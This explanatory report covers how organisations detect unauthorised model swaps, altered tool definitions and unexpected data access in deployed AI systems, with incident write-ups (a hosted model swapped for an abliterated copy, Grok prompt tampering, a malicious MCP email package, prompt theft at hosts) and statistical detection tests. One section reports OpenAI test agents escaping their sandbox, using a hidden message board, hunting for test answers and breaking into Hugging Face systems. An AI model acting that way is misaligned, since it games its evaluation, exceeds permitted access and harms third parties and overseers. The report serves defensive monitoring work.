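# Detecting unauthorised model swaps, unapproved tools and unexpected data access in deployed AI systems

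## What counts as a boundary violation in a deployed AI system

A deployed AI system is software in which a trained model answers real requests, often with access to other programs and to an organisation's records. Before the system goes live, the organisation normally tests it and approves a specific model, set of tools and level of data access. The approval describes the system as it was that day, but a supplier can later update the model, a reseller can serve a cheaper copy of it, or an administrator can widen its rights to a database. An attacker can also make any of these changes deliberately. The system may well answer as fluently as before. Detecting such changes, and limiting the harm before people take over, is part of monitoring deployed AI systems and draws on statistics, cryptography and ordinary computer security. Both tasks require a definition of an unapproved change.

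### The parts of a system and who controls them

The central component is the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training that determine how it turns an input into an output. Most organisations that use a large language model never hold its weights. They send requests to an endpoint, the network address of a hosted model, naming the model they want. The host looks up the name and runs a set of weights, but nothing in the request ensures that those weights belong to the named model.

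The host also chooses the model's numerical precision. Quantisation stores weights at lower precision to save memory and cost, and it can change the model's answers. DeepSeek (2026) reports that its downloadable model V4.1-Flash has 552 billion weights, which take up about 1.1 terabytes at 16 bits each and roughly a quarter of that at 4 bits. The official files already store the model's expert layers in a 4-bit format and nearly everything else in an 8-bit one, according to vLLM's guide to running the model, *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*. The relevant check is therefore whether the model runs at the precision that was tested, because low precision is not in itself a sign of tampering.

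The application is the software around the model. It places a system prompt, a block of standing instructions, before each user's message. It also provides tools, which are functions outside the model, such as a database lookup. The model receives a definition of each tool (name, description and parameter schema) and writes a request to call it, and the application carries out the call. The application uses credentials, meaning keys and accounts, to identify itself to endpoints and to data stores such as databases, document folders and search indexes. The permissions on those accounts determine what the system can reach, regardless of any restrictions in the system prompt. A gateway between the application and the model may pass requests on, and it can also log, route or block them. Some gateways belong to the customer and others to a reseller.

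*From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a review of security research on models sold as cloud services, divides a deployed system into five layers. With a public endpoint, the provider controls the first three: the supply of weights, the software that computes the answers, and the interface that checks callers and meters use. The application developer controls the fourth, where the prompt, retrieved documents and tool results are combined. The fifth is the output and whatever follows from it. In a private deployment, which is common in finance, healthcare and government, the weights run in an environment that the customer controls or audits. When a customer buys through a reseller, it can rely only on what the reseller says about where the model comes from.

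The division between developer and provider can change even within one arrangement. According to DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026), on 13 November 2026 the company began offering web search, file input and page reading through its existing interfaces. The service handles the tool calls and assembles the context. A developer who turns these features on hands part of the application layer to the provider, and the application's own log may no longer contain every tool call.

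### The approved baseline and the violation test

The approved baseline is the machine-readable record of the models, settings, tools and data access that a deployed system may have. It has to be machine-readable because a program must compare it with the running system many times a day. A program cannot make that comparison using a phrase like "a suitable commercial model" from a risk assessment.

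Write the state of the system at time *t* as a tuple:

*s*(*t*) = (*m*, *T*, *R*)

Let *s*(*t*) = (*m*, *T*, *R*) be the system's state at time *t*, where *m* is the model with its settings, *T* is the set of tools with their definitions, and *R* is the rights to data. Let *A* be the set of states that the baseline allows. The system is in violation at time *t* if *s*(*t*) is not in *A*. A single tool call or data read outside the baseline is also a boundary violation, even if the configuration looks right before and after it. Cause and intent don't matter, so a mistake in a deployment script and deliberate fraud are both violations, though they call for different responses.

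*A* has to be a set because a system can change without violating a boundary. Anthropic commits in *Model IDs and versioning* to never updating the weights or configuration behind an existing model ID, but warns that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around the model can change, occasionally causing minor differences in behaviour. If *A* held one exact state, a monitor would have to raise an alarm at each of these updates and at every new record in the customer's database, and people would soon ignore the alarms.

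A set of whole states also records which models, tools and data may be used together, which three separate lists would not. Suppose an organisation approves an older model as a stand-in, but only for drafting letters and without access to personal files. The model and the files are each on an approved list, but using them together is still forbidden. A monitor that checks each list separately will miss this violation.

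The approved baseline *A* also changes whenever someone with authority approves a new state, so each version needs a date. If a change takes effect on Wednesday but isn't approved until Friday, it was still a violation on Wednesday.

Zhou and colleagues define a narrower property, which they call service integrity, for what a customer buys from a model provider. For every request *x* in an agreed workload it requires

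*D*(*S*(*x*), *M*\*(*x*)) ≤ ε

where *S*(*x*) is the distribution of complete outputs from the service, *M*\*(*x*) the distribution from the contracted model, and *D* a distance on which the parties have agreed. The tolerance ε absorbs harmless numerical differences that arise from batching requests together and from different hardware. A second condition requires the bill to match the tokens (word fragments) that the service really consumed. Here too the approved thing is a region and not a point, and some statistical tests go further and accept any of several authorised configurations.

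The two definitions can conflict, because a different model whose answers stay within ε on the agreed workload has service integrity but still lies outside *A*. A buyer who cares only about answer quality might not mind, but an insurer probably should. The substitute may run in another country or under another company's data terms, and the agreed workload may not contain the one kind of input on which the two models' answers differ.

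### A worked example: the claims assistant

An imaginary insurer's claims handlers use an assistant to read files and draft letters. The assistant has one pinned model (a name tied to a fixed version), three tools, and read access to open claims. Its baseline uses hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a text, and it changes if a single character of the text changes.

| Part | Approved baseline of the claims assistant |
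|---|---|
| Model | One dated version, from the provider's own endpoint, at the precision the provider publishes; no fallback to another model |
| Settings | Temperature (the randomness of the wording) between 0 and 0.3; system prompt version 12 or 13, each with its hash |
| Tools | Any of three, each with the hash of its definition: `get_claim` fetches a claim file; `check_cover`, which an outside supplier runs, compares a claim with the policy wording; `draft_letter` returns a draft to the handler and cannot send it |
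| Credentials | One service account, which no other program uses |
| Data access | Read any claim whose status is "open"; no closed claims, no writing |

Even this short record allows at least sixteen states, because either of two system prompts can be combined with any of the eight possible subsets of three tools. Differences in temperature and in which claims are open add more. The next table applies the baseline to eight changes.

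| Change | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Forty claims open overnight and thirty close | Permitted | The data rule refers to a status, not to a list of files |
| `draft_letter` goes offline for a day | Permitted | The baseline allows any subset of the three tools |
| Requests start to pass through a reseller, which serves a 4-bit copy under the same model name | Violation | The endpoint differs, and so does the precision if the provider publishes a higher one |
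| The provider retires the model and, after due notice, sends its name to the successor | Violation | The weights differ, and notice is not approval |
| The supplier of `check_cover` adds a sentence to the tool's description | Violation | The hash no longer matches |
| An administrator gives the service account read access to closed claims, and the assistant never uses it | Violation | The right itself lies outside the baseline |
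| The provider updates a safety classifier, and refusals on injury claims double | Unclear | The baseline fixes weights and settings but omits the provider's filters |
| The assistant reads 3,000 open claims in an hour, against a usual 200 | Unclear | Each read is within its rights, and the baseline has no limit on volume |

A state is either in *A* or not, so formally there is no third verdict. A change is "unclear" when the people who wrote the baseline left out the dimension along which the system changed. The remedy is to amend the baseline, for instance by adding a ceiling of 500 reads an hour, rather than leave the decision to whoever is on duty. An unclear change is different from an undetected one. The insurer may be unable to tell from outside that a reseller runs a 4-bit copy of the model, but nobody would dispute the verdict once the facts were known.

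Even one new sentence in a tool description counts as a violation, because the description goes into the model's context as text and whoever edits it can give the model new instructions. Security researchers call a change that makes an already approved tool harmful a rug pull. A hash check can detect that a description changed but can't distinguish a rug pull from a corrected typo, so under this strict rule somebody has to review both.

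### Announced changes that the customer never chose

Providers publicly announce many of the changes that would take a customer's system outside its baseline. The provider has authorised these changes and usually has the right to make them, but the customer has not tested them.

When DeepSeek launched V4.1-Flash in September 2026, it announced that all requests for its larger model, `deepseek-v4-pro`, would go to V4.1-Flash, at V4.1-Flash prices, until a new Pro model appeared. *DeepSeek将继续提供V4 Pro API调用服务* (2026), a Chinese technology news report from IT之家, dates the first announcement to 9 September. On the 10th, DeepSeek postponed the change to 04:00 UTC (noon Beijing time) on the 14th, and on the 11th it cancelled the change in response to user demand. V4 Pro stayed available after the 14th, so a customer who had updated its baseline after the first notice would have started to flag the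 genuine V4 Pro as an unauthorised swap. Such a notice is a reason to test the successor, but the customer should change the baseline only after approving what the endpoint actually serves.

DeepSeek did replace the smaller model. It retired V4 Flash and an experimental version of it with image input, and according to the change log entry of 10 September, the old names "temporarily" route to V4.1 Flash. This is model substitution in the plain sense, because a different model with a new architecture runs under the approved name. It would be a violation for the claims assistant even though DeepSeek disclosed the change and V4.1 Flash does better on most of the published benchmarks.

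An alias, a model name that points to whichever version the provider currently prefers, also swaps the model, but less noticeably. DeepSeek's change log shows that `deepseek-chat` pointed to eight successive models between 10 December 2024 and 24 April 2026, with two of the switches a week apart in September 2025. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists another alias, `gpt-5.6`, which routes to `gpt-5.6-sol`. Anthropic's *The next generation of Claude Models* said that the company typically moved its aliases to a new version within a week of release, and recommended full dated names for production.

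You can't tell from a model's name whether it is an alias or a fixed version. Anthropic's `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias, but `claude-sonnet-4-6` is a fixed version, because the company dropped dates from its pinned names with the 4.6 generation. The snapshot list in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* is supposed to let developers lock in one version, and it contains a single, undated name, `gpt-6-astra`. Anyone writing a baseline needs to check the provider's rule for each generation of models.

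DeepSeek's current model names behave like aliases. The company put new weights behind `deepseek-v4-flash` on 31 July 2026, behind `deepseek-v4-pro` on 13 August and behind `deepseek-flash` on 17 October. *DeepSeek releases updated V4.1-Flash model it says completes tasks faster* (Riley, 2026) reported that the October version reached customers through the existing name at unchanged prices. DeepSeek's model card called it a "minor update". In the company's own tests, the score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks, rose from 31.2 to 42.3, and the answers became shorter. Most users probably welcomed both changes, but an insurer whose letters must contain certain legal notices might want to know about the shorter answers in case they omit those notices. Those who run the weights themselves can stay on the September version because both sets of files are public. However, vLLM's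 guide now selects the October files by default, so reinstalling without specifying the version would also swap the model.

A fallback is harder to classify, because the customer may have opted in to it. Anthropic screens requests to several Claude models with safety classifiers, and on its developer API a blocked request normally ends in a refusal. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes two ways to opt in to a retry on another model. The customer can name up to three fallback models or choose the "default" setting, under which Anthropic picks the model by the category of the refusal and may change its picks. A named list can go into *A* because the customer can test every model on it, whereas the default setting lets Anthropic choose part of *A*.

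In Anthropic's own apps, automatic model switching is on by default, and the app notifies the user and labels the answer. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* says that the checks cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, and that toxicology is among the subjects that can trigger them. A toxicology report in an injury claim could therefore bring in a second model even if no handler has typed anything about toxicology.

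This kind of disclosure helps customers only if their software reads it correctly. Anthropic's API includes the name of the model that answered in the response. But if the classifier intervenes partway through a streamed answer, the opening event will already have given the requested model's name, and the replacement's name comes later. For about an hour after a fallback, later turns of the conversation can go straight to the fallback model without the block that marks a handover. A monitor that records only the opening event, or only the handover blocks, will therefore log the wrong model some of the time.

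In an early notice, *Cyber Safety*, OpenAI warned that it might reroute requests that resemble cybersecurity work to GPT-5.2. At that point, only a test version of its command-line coding tool displayed a message when this happened, and other clients were due to follow within days. Until then, users of those clients had the general warning but no message marking individual rerouted answers.

An undisclosed change can also leave the model's name intact. WinBuzzer (2026) reported in June that Anthropic apologised for hidden guardrails in Claude Fable 5, which altered answers without notice when the company suspected distillation (the training of one model on another's outputs). Anthropic replaced them with a visible fallback to Claude Opus 4.8. Checking the model's name would presumably not have revealed the original guardrails. One argument for secrecy is that attackers can probe a visible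 safeguard more easily. Researchers objected that hidden degradation could distort their evaluations. It could also distort a customer's acceptance tests.

商傳媒's *AI模型名實不符引關注 恐衝擊服務合約及法律證據* (2026), a Taiwanese news article, distinguishes a replaced model from one run at lower precision and one whose weights drift while its name stays the same. This distinction is useful for detection because a log of model names can reveal only a replacement, and only if the provider reports the names truthfully.

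### Where a violation can enter

Zhou and colleagues also draw five trust boundaries, lines between parties that cannot take one another's good behaviour for granted. In the claims assistant they fall as follows:

- **Client and interface.** Everything an outside caller learns from the model or does to it passes here, including the text of the answers and their timing.
- **Tenant and tenant.** The insurer's requests share machines with those of the provider's other customers.
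- **Inside the prompt.** The developer's instructions, the handler's question and third-party text such as a claimant's PDF end up in one sequence of tokens. Current models have no point at which anything enforces the difference in rank between them.
- **Customer and provider, or any intermediary.** The insurer hands over data and gets back claims about which model ran and how much it consumed.
- **Provider and upstream suppliers.** Training data, model files and software libraries come in here.

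The reseller's 4-bit copy crosses the boundary between customer and provider. A sentence in a claimant's PDF that induces the assistant to read files in bulk crosses the boundary inside the prompt. The administrator who opens up the closed claims crosses no boundary in the scheme, because everything happens within the insurer. The scheme maps threats between organisations, so a baseline must also cover threats from colleagues. The scheme also counts tool definitions among the developer's own assets, but the supplier writes the definition for `check_cover`.

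Customers have the least visibility at the boundary between themselves and the provider. According to Zhou and colleagues, they can see what the provider served and charged only through the interface. The review coded 120 studies and evaluated the 50 defences among them. Customers could not adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware mechanisms that protect against the provider on their own. Behavioural integrity, which covers jailbreaks and prompt injection, accounted for 44.2% of the studies, while service integrity, availability and cost, and accountability together accounted for 13.3%. These shares come from a selected sample and probably understate the imbalance, because the review included only representative work on behavioural integrity but tried to cover the other areas completely.

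### Monitoring categories and scattered logs

Official guidance on monitoring is at an early stage. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its document AI 800-4 in March 2026. For it Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, drew on three workshops held in 2025 and a review of 87 papers. They sort monitoring into six categories:

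- functionality (does the system still work as intended?)
- operations (is the service consistent across its infrastructure?)
- human factors (is the system transparent to people, and of high quality?)
- security (is it safe from attack and misuse?)
- compliance (does it follow the relevant rules?)
- large-scale impacts (does it promote human flourishing?)

None of the six categories directly covers whether the running system is the approved one. A swapped model could show up under functionality, as a drop in quality, or under operations. Expanded data access rights fall under security or compliance, depending on who notices them. In many organisations those are different teams, and each may assume the other is watching. The NIST document records what practitioners and the literature reported, so it is good evidence that they find monitoring hard, but it doesn't show how often monitoring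 fails. It also leaves open how often to check, which matters because an hourly check can miss a swap that lasts ten minutes.

NIST's *New Report*, the institute's summary, lists "fragmented logging across distributed infrastructure" among the barriers. This fragmentation makes the violation test harder to apply to the claims assistant. To establish the assistant's state at 14:05 on a given day, the insurer needs the model's name from the provider's response, the tool hashes from the application, the account's permissions from the identity system and the actual reads from the database's audit log. These records have separate clocks and retention periods, and often share no identifier. Each record can look normal while the combination lies outside *A*, as when an approved stand-in model has the wrong files open. The insurer can catch such a combination only if the application generates a request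 number once and every component the insurer controls logs it next to the provider's identifier for the response.

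## Incident reports of swapped models, altered tools and unexpected access

### The Prime Intellect swap, November 2026

In November 2026 an intruder changed the weights behind a Prime Intellect endpoint but left the model's name as it was. Prime Intellect hosts open models and rents out computing power, and customers used the endpoint to reach DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. In its *Notice regarding deepseek/deepseek-v4.1-flash, 8 to 10 November 2026* (2026), the company reports that the intruder replaced a deployment behind the endpoint with an abliterated copy, meaning one altered so that it seldom or never refuses a request. The altered copy ran for 53 hours and 11 minutes, from 01:24 UTC on 8 November to 06:35 UTC on 10 November.

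The intruder didn't have to train anything, because the altered weights were already public. The security company ThreatDown counted more than 6,000 similar models on the sharing platform Hugging Face that their publishers tag with words like "abliterated" or "uncensored", and people downloaded them 22 million times in 30 days. The intruder didn't change the tokenizer (which cuts text into tokens), the chat template (which arranges a conversation for the model) or the serving configuration, so a monitor that compared settings or logged model names would not have detected the change.

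Prime Intellect later tested the altered weights. It found no effect on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, or on τ-bench, which tests whether a model can use tools and follow rules. It also ran three collections of harmful requests that a safe model ought to refuse:

| Test | Prompts | Refusals, original model | Refusals, altered copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 100 | 98 | 1 |
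| StrongREJECT | 313 | 304 | 2 |
| HarmBench | 240 | 198 | 0 |

So a customer who checked the endpoint every day with an ordinary quality test would have passed the altered copy every day.

Prime Intellect doesn't explain how anyone noticed the swap. The public learned of it indirectly. Faisal (*Hackers Quietly Swapped a Hosted DeepSeek Model for 53 Hours*, 2026) reported that OpenRouter, a gateway to many hosts, emailed the customers whose requests it had routed to the endpoint, and that one of them posted the email. According to that email, the attacker had administrative access, and traffic began to move back to the original model at 05:38 UTC on 10 November. Somebody had presumably found the problem by then, about 52 hours after the swap began. The endpoint kept running on the original model for almost three more days, until Prime Intellect took the cluster out of service.

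The company contacted the affected customers and advised those who relied on the model's refusals to review their outputs from the period. Prime Intellect's endpoints store no requests, so only customers who had kept their own logs could do this, and the host could not count the answers that the original model would have refused.

Prime Intellect found no evidence that the intruder recorded or removed any prompts. It bases this on every version of the attacker's software, the machines' disks and memory, and records of the attacker's sessions, which together are much stronger evidence than the absence of an alarm. It doesn't disclose how the intruder got in, how many requests reached the altered copy or what share of the endpoint's traffic that was. The notice came out on 19 November, nine days after the swap ended. Its web page has a tag to keep it out of search engine listings, perhaps only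 because that is the site's default for advisories, so anyone counting such incidents could easily miss it.

### What refusal probes would have shown

A customer could have caught this particular change by sending a few requests that the approved model nearly always refuses. Take the JailbreakBench results as probabilities. The honest model then complies with a harmful request with probability *h* = 0.02, and the altered copy with probability *a* = 0.99. If the customer sends three such requests and gets three compliant answers, the probabilities are

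honest model: *h*³ = 0.02³ = 0.000008

altered copy: *a*³ = 0.99³ ≈ 0.97

The altered copy is therefore about 120,000 times as likely as the unaltered one to give three compliant answers. Three short requests would have been nearly conclusive if they had all reached the altered copy.

They might not have. The intruder replaced one deployment, and if others behind the same endpoint went on serving the original model, this was a partial substitution, in which only some requests go to the wrong model. Suppose the altered deployment served a fraction *f* of requests. The chance that at least one of *n* probes reaches it is

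1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

which for *f* = 0.25 and *n* = 10 gives 1 − 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.94.

Reaching the altered copy isn't quite the same as detecting it, though. The honest model also complies now and then, and in a batch of ten probes it does so at least once with probability 0.18. A customer who raised an alarm at every compliant answer would get a false one in almost every fifth batch. The customer needs a threshold, and the threshold costs some sensitivity. With a quarter of the traffic affected, a single probe gets a compliant answer with probability

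*f* × *a* + (1 − *f*) × *h* = 0.25 × 0.99 + 0.75 × 0.02 ≈ 0.26

and the usual binomial formula gives the chance of an alarm under different rules:

| Alarm if the model complies with | Honest model (false alarm) | All requests go to the altered copy | A quarter of requests go to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 probes | 0.000008 | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| at least 1 of 10 | 0.18 | over 0.99 | 0.95 |
| at least 2 of 10 | 0.016 | over 0.99 | 0.78 |
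| at least 3 of 10 | 0.0009 | over 0.99 | 0.51 |
| at least 4 of 20 | 0.0006 | over 0.99 | 0.81 |

The rule that is almost perfect against a complete swap is nearly useless when only a quarter of the traffic is affected. Repeating the test largely solves this problem. If the customer applies the fourth rule (at least three of ten) every hour, an endpoint with no swap triggers a false alarm about once in seven weeks, and a swap affecting a quarter of requests is detected after two hours on average, compared with the 53 hours that the real swap lasted.

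All of this assumes that the probes are independent, which may be wrong for two reasons. A gateway may keep a customer on one deployment for a while, so ten probes in a row would count for little more than one. The approved model's two compliant answers in a hundred also probably come from particular prompts, so they would recur at the next test. The customer can address the second problem by testing candidate prompts on the approved model and dropping any it ever complies with. The choice of prompts matters a lot. The original model complied with 42 of the 240 HarmBench requests, and with prompts like those, an hourly test that looks for three compliant answers out of three would give a false alarm about every eight days.

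Refusal probes also detect only changes that affect refusals. They might miss a cheaper, lower-precision copy of the model or a copy with a hidden backdoor, because either could refuse as reliably as the original. The provider's abuse filters may flag a customer who sends harmful requests every hour. Comparing the hash of the loaded weights with the approved hash would have exposed the swap without probes, but only Prime Intellect could have done that.

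### Three changes to Grok's system prompt in 2025

An insider can change a model's behaviour just as thoroughly without changing its weights. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports three occasions in 2025 when a modified system prompt reached users of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. xAI blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

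In February, somebody instructed Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. The instruction was in force only briefly. xAI engineer Igor Babuschkin said the company reverted it as soon as users began pointing out what Grok was omitting, according to aggregoctt's *xAI blames Grok's obsession with white genocide on an 'unauthorized modification'*, a repost of a news story. The Decoder reports that xAI blamed a former OpenAI employee.

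The second change went live on 14 May at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time. It directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Users again found the change first, and xAI fixed it after a few hours, as heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* reported. In a statement reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI admitted that someone had circumvented its code review for prompt changes. It promised additional checks, a 24-hour monitoring team and publication of Grok's system prompts on GitHub. xAI did not disclose who had made the change, as Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025) noted. It also did not explain how that person had such extensive access or why the change at first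 went unnoticed.

In the third case, in July, Grok posted antisemitic messages. xAI later apologised and said an update to the code around the model had reactivated old instructions for about 16 hours. By xAI's account, this accident lasted longer than the May incident, which someone had caused deliberately.

Users noticed so quickly partly because Grok answers in public. Thousands of people can see the same odd reply and discuss it, and a chatbot that raises South African politics in an unrelated conversation is hard to overlook. The insurer's claims assistant does not write for the public. If someone added a line to its prompt that made its letters slightly more discouraging to one group of claimants, each handler would see only a few letters a day, all of them plausible. I expect such a change would go unnoticed for much longer than a few hours, but no public case shows whether this is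 right, and a change that subtle might never become public.

Publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub offers limited protection, because someone who can bypass code review and edit the prompt running on xAI's servers can leave the published copy unchanged. The insurer's baseline avoids this problem by storing a hash of each approved prompt, provided that a program compares it with a hash of the prompt the application actually sends.

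### The postmark-mcp package, September 2025

In the Grok cases, the owner's staff changed something they already had access to, whereas users of the package postmark-mcp installed the change themselves. The package let AI assistants send email through Postmark, a commercial mail service, using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard by which AI applications discover and call tools. An independent developer unconnected to Postmark had published it on npm, the public registry for JavaScript software. Fifteen versions worked as described, but version 1.0.16, from 17 September 2025, added one line of code that sent a blind copy of every outgoing email to an address the developer controlled.

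The security company Koi Security found the line and made it public about a week later, after its scanning software flagged the new version's behaviour. The developer then removed the package from npm. This stopped new installations, but existing ones kept copying mail until their owners uninstalled them. Postmark said it had nothing to do with the package and advised users to remove it, check their mail logs and change any credentials they had sent by email.

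Nobody has published a count of the copied emails. Koi Security put downloads at about 1,500 a week and guessed that some 300 organisations were using the package, assuming that about a fifth of downloads led to real use. Automated build systems and researchers also download packages, so the true number of organisations could be much lower.

This is a rug pull in the strict sense, because people had adopted a working tool before it turned harmful. It also shows a gap in the claims assistant's baseline, which stores a hash of each tool's definition. The developer of postmark-mcp changed the code that sends the message and didn't need to change the tool's name, description or parameters, so a definition hash would still have matched. The insurer would also have had to pin the package version and its code, which it can't do for a tool like `check_cover` that runs on the supplier's own servers.

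The assistants worked properly. They called an approved tool with the right arguments, and their logs would have recorded an ordinary email to the expected recipient. The extra address appeared only between the package and Postmark, so the advice to check the mail logs was sensible.

### OpenAI's test agents at Hugging Face, July 2026

In the most serious of these cases, an AI system under test gained unauthorised access on its own. OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models, an internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol, could find and exploit software flaws. The models ran as agents in an environment designed to keep them off the open internet. OpenAI had turned off some of the safeguards it uses in its products to see the models' full ability. The agents got out, looked for the answers to their test tasks, and between 11 and 13 July broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems.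 According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

Because this test used reduced safeguards, it is weak evidence about how OpenAI's commercial products behave. It is much better evidence about monitoring, since a large, well-funded company had tools monitoring a boundary and took weeks to act on what those tools detected.

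Around 26 May, more than six weeks before the break-in, an internal team saw an agent using a shared software service as an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about unusual network activity. Responders traced it to agents in ExploitGym, the cybersecurity evaluation, and also found the message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the shared service. On 5 July, responders found that somebody had gained administrator control of it. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the paths the agents had used. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

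Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes this as a failure to act on several warnings, and OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response. At the time, each signal had its own explanation, either a security test that looked like an attack or a service that had broken down under load, and responders fixed the immediate problem. Some people at the company had seen the agents' message board in May, but in early July the leaders in charge of incident response didn't know that the agents had built it or why it mattered.

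Hugging Face detected the break-in first. According to its *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026, the company uses language models to sort its security alerts, and a combination of signals revealed the intrusion. It then ran AI agents over a log of more than 17,000 actions and reconstructed the timeline in hours instead of the days it would normally expect. It could tell that an autonomous system had carried out the attack, but not whose system it was.

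On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual account activity. Responders began to stop the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, 5 hours and 34 minutes later. In the meantime the agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors.

Nobody connected the two investigations until 20 July. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after its own incident. Hugging Face had also found the address of an internal OpenAI service in its evidence. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* calculates that at least a week passed between the first problematic behaviour and OpenAI's realisation. The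 delay was eight weeks if counted from the observations in May.

OpenAI took even longer to stop everything. It blocked the evaluation on 20 July and reported that all workloads of the research model's family had been shut down by the 23rd, but on the 29th it found one more version still running, with little traffic. An organisation can only stop the systems it knows about, which is a practical reason to keep the approved baseline complete, even for experiments.

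Both companies changed their rules afterwards. At Hugging Face, a serious alert now pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. If the on-call teams cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are to pause the activity. Pausing is therefore now the default, whereas on 27 June the staff needed a reason to stop the run. OpenAI is also building a mechanism to end evaluations when nobody answers the page. This seems wise because the alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all came on a Saturday or Sunday, the break-in at Hugging Face ran over a weekend, and the Prime Intellect swap began on a Sunday, although five dates are too few to prove a pattern.

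OpenAI also claims that the monitor it now runs over its models' written reasoning would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. That may be right, but the company made the comparison after it knew what to look for, and the claim is hard to assess without the monitor's false-alarm rate on ordinary runs. OpenAI had already received an alert two weeks before the break-in, so another would have helped only if the people who received it had stopped the run.

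The analysis pointed to a warning sign that is easier to monitor, repeated failure at the same task. No model had ever solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that could not finish their work by permitted means looked for other means. If this holds elsewhere, a monitor should watch an agent more closely after repeated failures.

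Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack log with commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. Hugging Face advises vetting such a model before an incident. Otherwise, a team may end up connecting an untested model to its most sensitive records during an emergency.

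The two companies' accounts are better evidence than Prime Intellect's notice because each company holds logs that can be used to check the other's account. Both accounts still come from the parties involved. OpenAI commissioned an outside assessment of the models' behaviour from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, and METR has called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. OpenAI is still reviewing its own response process separately, and its technical report gives no reason for the advice of 27 June.

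### Stolen prompts at three hosts, and the problem of counting

In the cases so far, someone came across the violation and reported it. Researchers at Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company, instead searched for violations deliberately. According to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026), they planted unique web links and credentials in about two million prompts between July and November 2026 and waited for someone to use them. Each secret could only have come from one prompt, so any use of it meant that somebody had read that prompt.

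Researchers found that attackers were copying prompts inside three companies that host AI models. The earliest breach began in mid-July, and none of the hosts knew they had been breached until the researchers told them. In the largest breach, the attacker took every planted key that passed through during several short periods in late October, and in some cases tried the keys within hours. Some of the stolen requests carried a "Zero Data Retention" setting, which means the host promises not to store the prompt. HD Moore, who leads research at Dragos, pointed out that this setting gives no protection once an attacker is inside the host. OpenRouter removed the three hosts, stopped offering 125 endpoints as Zero Data Retention and notified the customers who might be affected.

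The same research found violations that required no break-in. One router quietly forwarded some of its traffic to a marketplace, where sellers offered models at the lowest prices and kept the requests. Another seller adds about 1,000 hidden tokens to every prompt. For the claims assistant, the first would be an unapproved endpoint and the second an unapproved system prompt, and the insurer would have no direct sign of either. The researchers say the attackers almost certainly copied real customers' prompts along with the planted ones, but they don't know how many real prompts were copied.

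These incidents can't measure how common such violations are, because an incident becomes public only if somebody notices it and somebody then reports it. To use invented figures, if one swap in ten came to light and one in five of those led to a public notice, there would be fifty swaps for every public notice. Nobody knows the real fractions, and they surely differ between kinds of violation. A chatbot that misbehaves in public has a good chance of making the news, while a host that serves a slightly cheaper copy of a model has almost no chance.

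The Dragos results show that the first fraction can be very low, since all three hosts had missed thefts on their own machines. But even a deliberate search like this one misses anyone who copied the prompts and never used the planted links or keys. To estimate a rate, researchers would need to test a defined set of endpoints and report the clean ones too.

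## Laboratory tests that detect a changed model from its outputs

The reliability of an endpoint survey depends on the test it uses, and researchers can measure a test's errors only when they already know whether the model has changed. In a laboratory they know because they make the change themselves. They take a model with public weights, quantise it, train it a little further or replace it with another, and count how often the test reports a change. All the tests below use only what an ordinary customer can send and receive.

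### From a tolerance to a statistical test

For service integrity, the distance *D* between the endpoint's distribution of answers and the contracted model's must stay within the tolerance ε for every prompt in the workload. Zhou and colleagues count reasoning tokens that the customer never sees as part of those answers. A customer can't compute *D*, because an endpoint returns single answers and not distributions. One answer proves almost nothing, since any large model could have written "Thank you for your claim". The practical question is whether two collections of answers come from the same distribution. If *P* is the distribution of a reference and *Q* that of the endpoint, a test decides between

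*H*₀: *P* = *Q*

*H*₁: *P* ≠ *Q*

The test measures the difference between the two collections and computes a p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if *H*₀ is true. It raises an alarm when the p-value falls below a chosen level α, so α is the false-alarm rate. The test's power is the share of real changes it flags. Most of these studies set α at 0.05. That is reasonable for a single audit, but a customer who tested every hour would get 24 × 0.05 = 1.2 false alarms a day on average.

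*H*₀ is stricter than service integrity because it allows no tolerance ε. With enough samples, a test of exact equality will flag a difference too small to matter. In practice, the test tolerates small differences because it uses few samples, so the tolerance depends on the sampling budget rather than on what the parties agreed.

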